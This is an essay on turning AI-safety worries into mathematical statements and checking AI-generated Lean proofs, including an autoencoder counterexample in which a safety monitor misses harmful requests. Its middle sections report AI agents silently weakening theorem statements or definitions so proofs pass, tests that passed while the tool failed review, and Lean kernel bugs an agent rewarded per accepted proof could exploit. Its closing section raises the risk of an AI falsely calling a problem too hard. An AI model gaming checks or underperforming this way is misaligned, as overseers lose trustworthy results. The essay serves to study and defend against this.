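| Does a network's complexity rise each time its training error drops? | Run the usual estimator along a simulated training run |
| When does an agent learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin"? | Two hidden neurons in a one-dimensional game |

Another problem is to determine which method a network will learn for multiplying in a finite group when several are equally good. The remaining problem is to determine when a sparse autoencoder recovers the true directions of concepts that tend to occur together.

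Many of the candidate problems came from AI systems. One night in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. He then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each was really open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting list for a public repository, Math for AI Safety (MAIS). A companion collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, holds Lean proofs and verdicts on the solutions people submit.

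While checking the FairBot problem, Sol noticed a gap in Critch's proof of the bounded Löb theorem, published in a logic journal in 2019, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. The Lean proof by Duclaux and colleagues covers only their own proof system, so anyone who wants an explicit search limit for a standard proof system still has to show that that system meets one of the theorem's conditions.

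An AI system can search the literature for a solution and look for holes in a definition, so I'd trust such an audit more on those points than on whether an answer would make any system safer. That depends on what developers would do with the answer, and one AI system's opinion of another's suggestions is weak evidence of what they would do.

### From a worry to a statement

For the autoencoder problem, the concern in one sentence might be that a safety team's monitor misses harmful requests because its tool for reading the network has blended "this is harmful" with "the user asked for this". People often write down a topic instead, such as "understand the geometry of concepts". A sign of this mistake is that nobody can describe a result that would be bad news.

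Suppose the network has only the concepts "harmful" and "requested". Each has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to the other's, and is either absent or active at strength 1. The tool must write every stored vector exactly as a combination of two directions of length 1. It chooses the directions that make the sum of the strengths' absolute values as small as possible on average.

A natural guess is that the tool finds the true directions as long as each concept sometimes occurs alone. It is false. Suppose both concepts are active half the time and each is active alone a quarter of the time. The true directions then give an average total of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Now keep the "harmful" direction and tilt the "requested" one 20 degrees towards it:

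- Both concepts together need 1.06 of the tilted direction and 0.64 of "harmful", a total of 1.70 instead of 2.
- "Requested" alone needs 1.06 of the tilted direction and −0.36 of "harmful", a total of 1.43 instead of 1.
- "Harmful" alone still needs 1.

The average falls to 1.46, so the tool selects the tilted pair over the true one. A monitor that used the tilted pair and raised an alarm when "harmful" read above 0.7 would miss every harmful thing that a user requested. In general, a slight tilt lowers the average whenever the two concepts occur together more often than "requested" occurs alone.

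Checking a statement for counterexamples can take only a few lines of arithmetic, and a project that skips the check can lose far more time. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI-assisted library of statistical learning theory in which three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One claimed that the area under a curve that both rises and falls is at most the area of a rectangle as tall as the curve at one end. This fails for the curve x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which has height 0 at both ends, so the rectangle has area 0, while the area under the curve is 1/6. The agent kept reporting an unfinished proof and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites until a person built counterexamples. *AI4SLT* sensibly recommends rechecking the statement when a proof stays stuck.

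The counterexample above also shows that the project needs to settle whether strengths can be negative. The counterexample needs a strength of −0.36, but many sparse autoencoders forbid negative strengths, and under that rule the guess is true. With only two directions, the strengths for the pair are the strengths for "harmful" plus those for "requested". Each of those two sets of strengths totals at least 1, and nothing can cancel, so the strengths for the pair total at least 2.

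That theorem would give the safety team false reassurance, because it covers only two directions and real tools have many more. If this tool has a third direction, it will place it halfway between the other two, as in the earlier example of a merged direction, because representing both concepts together takes less strength that way. This will happen even if the concepts hardly ever occur together. The "harmful" direction will then read zero whenever a user has asked for the harm.

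One warning sign was that the result of the theorem with two directions didn't depend on how often the concepts occurred together, even though that was the whole worry. Another was that a small change in the rules reversed the answer. When that happens, the mathematician has to find out which rules the real tool follows before proving anything longer.

### When the agent proves something else

Once the statement is settled, an AI agent can look for the proof. The most common problem I found in these projects is that the agent proves a different statement. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model silently changed statements to make them easier to prove. The researchers noticed only when they reached the top-level theorem, whose proof needed the original statements. The mathematician on Manifund has seen Claude Code,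 Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally do the same with definitions. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks in one project because of a shortcut in a definition.

An agent can also make a theorem trivial by putting its conclusion among the hypotheses, as in "If the tool finds the true directions, it finds the true directions." In a longer statement, the repetition is easy to miss. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) therefore uses an automatic check that compares the wording of each theorem's hypotheses with its conclusion and rejects suspicious matches.

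The Manifund proposal has a simple defence against an agent proving the wrong statement. A person writes the definitions and the theorem in one file, without AI help, and the agent writes the proof in another. A program called Comparator then checks that the agent proved the statement in the first file. The applicant asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six, which is cheap if the statements turn out to be useful.

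Even an honest translation into Lean can go wrong, because Lean's conventions differ from a mathematician's. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe an agent that formalises "3/2 = 1.5" without saying which kind of number it means. Lean assumes natural numbers, where division rounds down, so the agent gets a correct proof that 3/2 = 1. Lean also sets 2/0 to 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 to 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) used automatic checks for such problems and found 399 proven defects in published sets of Lean problems.

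The same mistake could make a safety theorem useless. Suppose a specification requires harms/trials ≤ 1/1000, with both counts as natural numbers. Lean rounds both 1/1000 and 999/1000 down to 0, so a system that does harm in 999 of 1,000 trials meets the specification. Small test lemmas, such as one stating that this system fails, can quickly expose the error.

Formalising is still worthwhile, for published results as well as new ones. Besides the gap in Critch's proof, *GenLimitLib* (2026) reports a gap in the proof of a published theorem about algorithms that learn to generate a language. The proof tracked the best collection found so far and assumed it would stay the best as the list grew. A short repair preserved both the algorithm and the theorem.

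### Bugs in Lean itself

In 2026 AI systems also became good at finding bugs in the kernel, Lean's trusted core. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release note (Lean, 2026). The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain parameters that a type declares but never uses. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving a report that reduced the exploit to a proof of "false".

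An independent checker called nanoda should have caught the error, but a week-old version of it also accepted the proof. That version had a bug unrelated to the other checker's, and the proof's invalid step was in a place where both checkers would miss it. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

A mathematician would be very unlikely to run into these bugs by accident, since exploiting them means bypassing Lean's normal input and sending declarations straight to the kernel. An agent rewarded for every accepted proof might discover how to do this. Bugs outside the kernel can also be exploited. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a short, nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in how it cuts up strings of text, which has also been fixed.

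Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that compiler bugs could still cause trouble, so the developers had AI translate that kernel into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. I think this makes the kernel a smaller worry than the statement for most alignment projects, because kernels don't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. For example, they all accept a proof that 3/2 = 1, which is true in Lean when the numbers are natural numbers because division then rounds down.

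### A second reader

Somebody who didn't write the statement should read it. This can fail at the start if they can't run the code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

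The reader then has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena counted, about 38 have code that omits the paper's main theorem. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

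The written proof needs its own check, even when there is a Lean proof of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof it was supposed to verify. Lean can establish the theorem despite such a mismatch, but a developer who reads the written proof to learn which assumptions to monitor could monitor the wrong ones.

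Reading a statement includes reading every definition it depends on. Yanahama and Sannai's tool finds these definitions and leaves out whatever matters only to the proof. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it cut the list from 227 items to 14. In a digital signatures project that consisted mostly of definitions, it removed only about 27% on average. Alignment projects will probably be more like the signatures project, because so much of their work is in the definitions.

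Proving a theorem can sometimes provide evidence that its definitions are right. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena says its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and that the best evidence they are right is that the theorem has a proof. This makes sense, because leaving out one of the groups would make the classification false. A proof of a safety theorem doesn't offer the same reassurance, because accidentally defining "safe" too weakly usually makes the theorem easier to prove.

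The second reader should therefore try to break the statement. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built a tool for checking the results of other software. The agents' own tests passed in every round, yet the tool failed four of six independent reviews. One reviewer got it to certify a false result by using a symbol that two parts of the tool parsed differently.

### Trying it on a network

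The autoencoder theorem assumes that the two concepts are perpendicular, that each has strength 0 or 1, and that the autoencoder reproduces every vector exactly. None of these assumptions will hold exactly for a language model, where the autoencoder also has to represent a huge number of concepts with a limited number of directions. A team could start with a small network in which it has planted the concepts, and check whether the autoencoder assigns a direction to the pair.

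Levine's survey describes a convenient target in real models. Arditi and colleagues found that, in several public chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. A team could check whether a sparse autoencoder finds this direction, and whether the autoencoder's reading drops when another concept is also active. The team should also overwrite the reading and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because a direction can predict refusal without causing it.

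The failure of these tests is hardest to notice when they share the theorem's assumptions. Levine's hypothetical tool for proving inequalities does well on examples withheld from its training, because they reuse the same standard forms. Mathematicians then find that it fails when two sides are equal or a denominator is zero. Similarly, if the autoencoder team plants only perpendicular concepts, it will learn nothing about concepts that aren't perpendicular. A test result that clearly contradicts the theorem is more useful. If a tool separates two concepts that the theorem implies it should blend, some hypothesis is false for that model, and the team can vary the hypotheses one at a time to find out which.

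### What mathematicians should do now

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks an AI laboratory is the best place for him to work on it. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, argues that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of AI "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". A laboratory gives him access to the largest models, which the last step of a project needs. It also employs him to study the safety of its own products, so outsiders will want to check his results.

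Twenty-five other medallists are more worried about mathematics. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They write that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing "true/false" statements could damage the ground from which new ideas grow. In alignment, I think they are right about definitions, because somebody has to understand a definition before anyone can judge whether it fits. They are less obviously right about proofs, because people can rely on a safety theorem without understanding why it is true, provided they have understood what it states and checked its assumptions.

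There may also be too little time. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes the November proof as a hopeful sign because Claude did superhuman research for a long time without supervision and, as far as anyone has reported, caused no trouble. He hopes such systems can now do alignment research. But while Lean rejects false proofs, it can't detect a lack of effort, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had wrongly called the problem too hard.

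A commenter replied that the news is good only if a lasting solution to alignment exists for such a system to find, and suspected that any solution would be much harder to find than a proof that P ≠ NP. Levine says the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems until there is a sound science of AI.

The Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence either way on this point, because Riemann stated it precisely in 1859 and everyone agreed what would count as a proof. Most alignment problems have no such statement, and nobody has yet shown that AI systems can supply one that people would accept. If time is short, that favours problems like the autoencoder one, where a mathematician can write down a first case in an afternoon and find out within weeks whether it is relevant to a real model.
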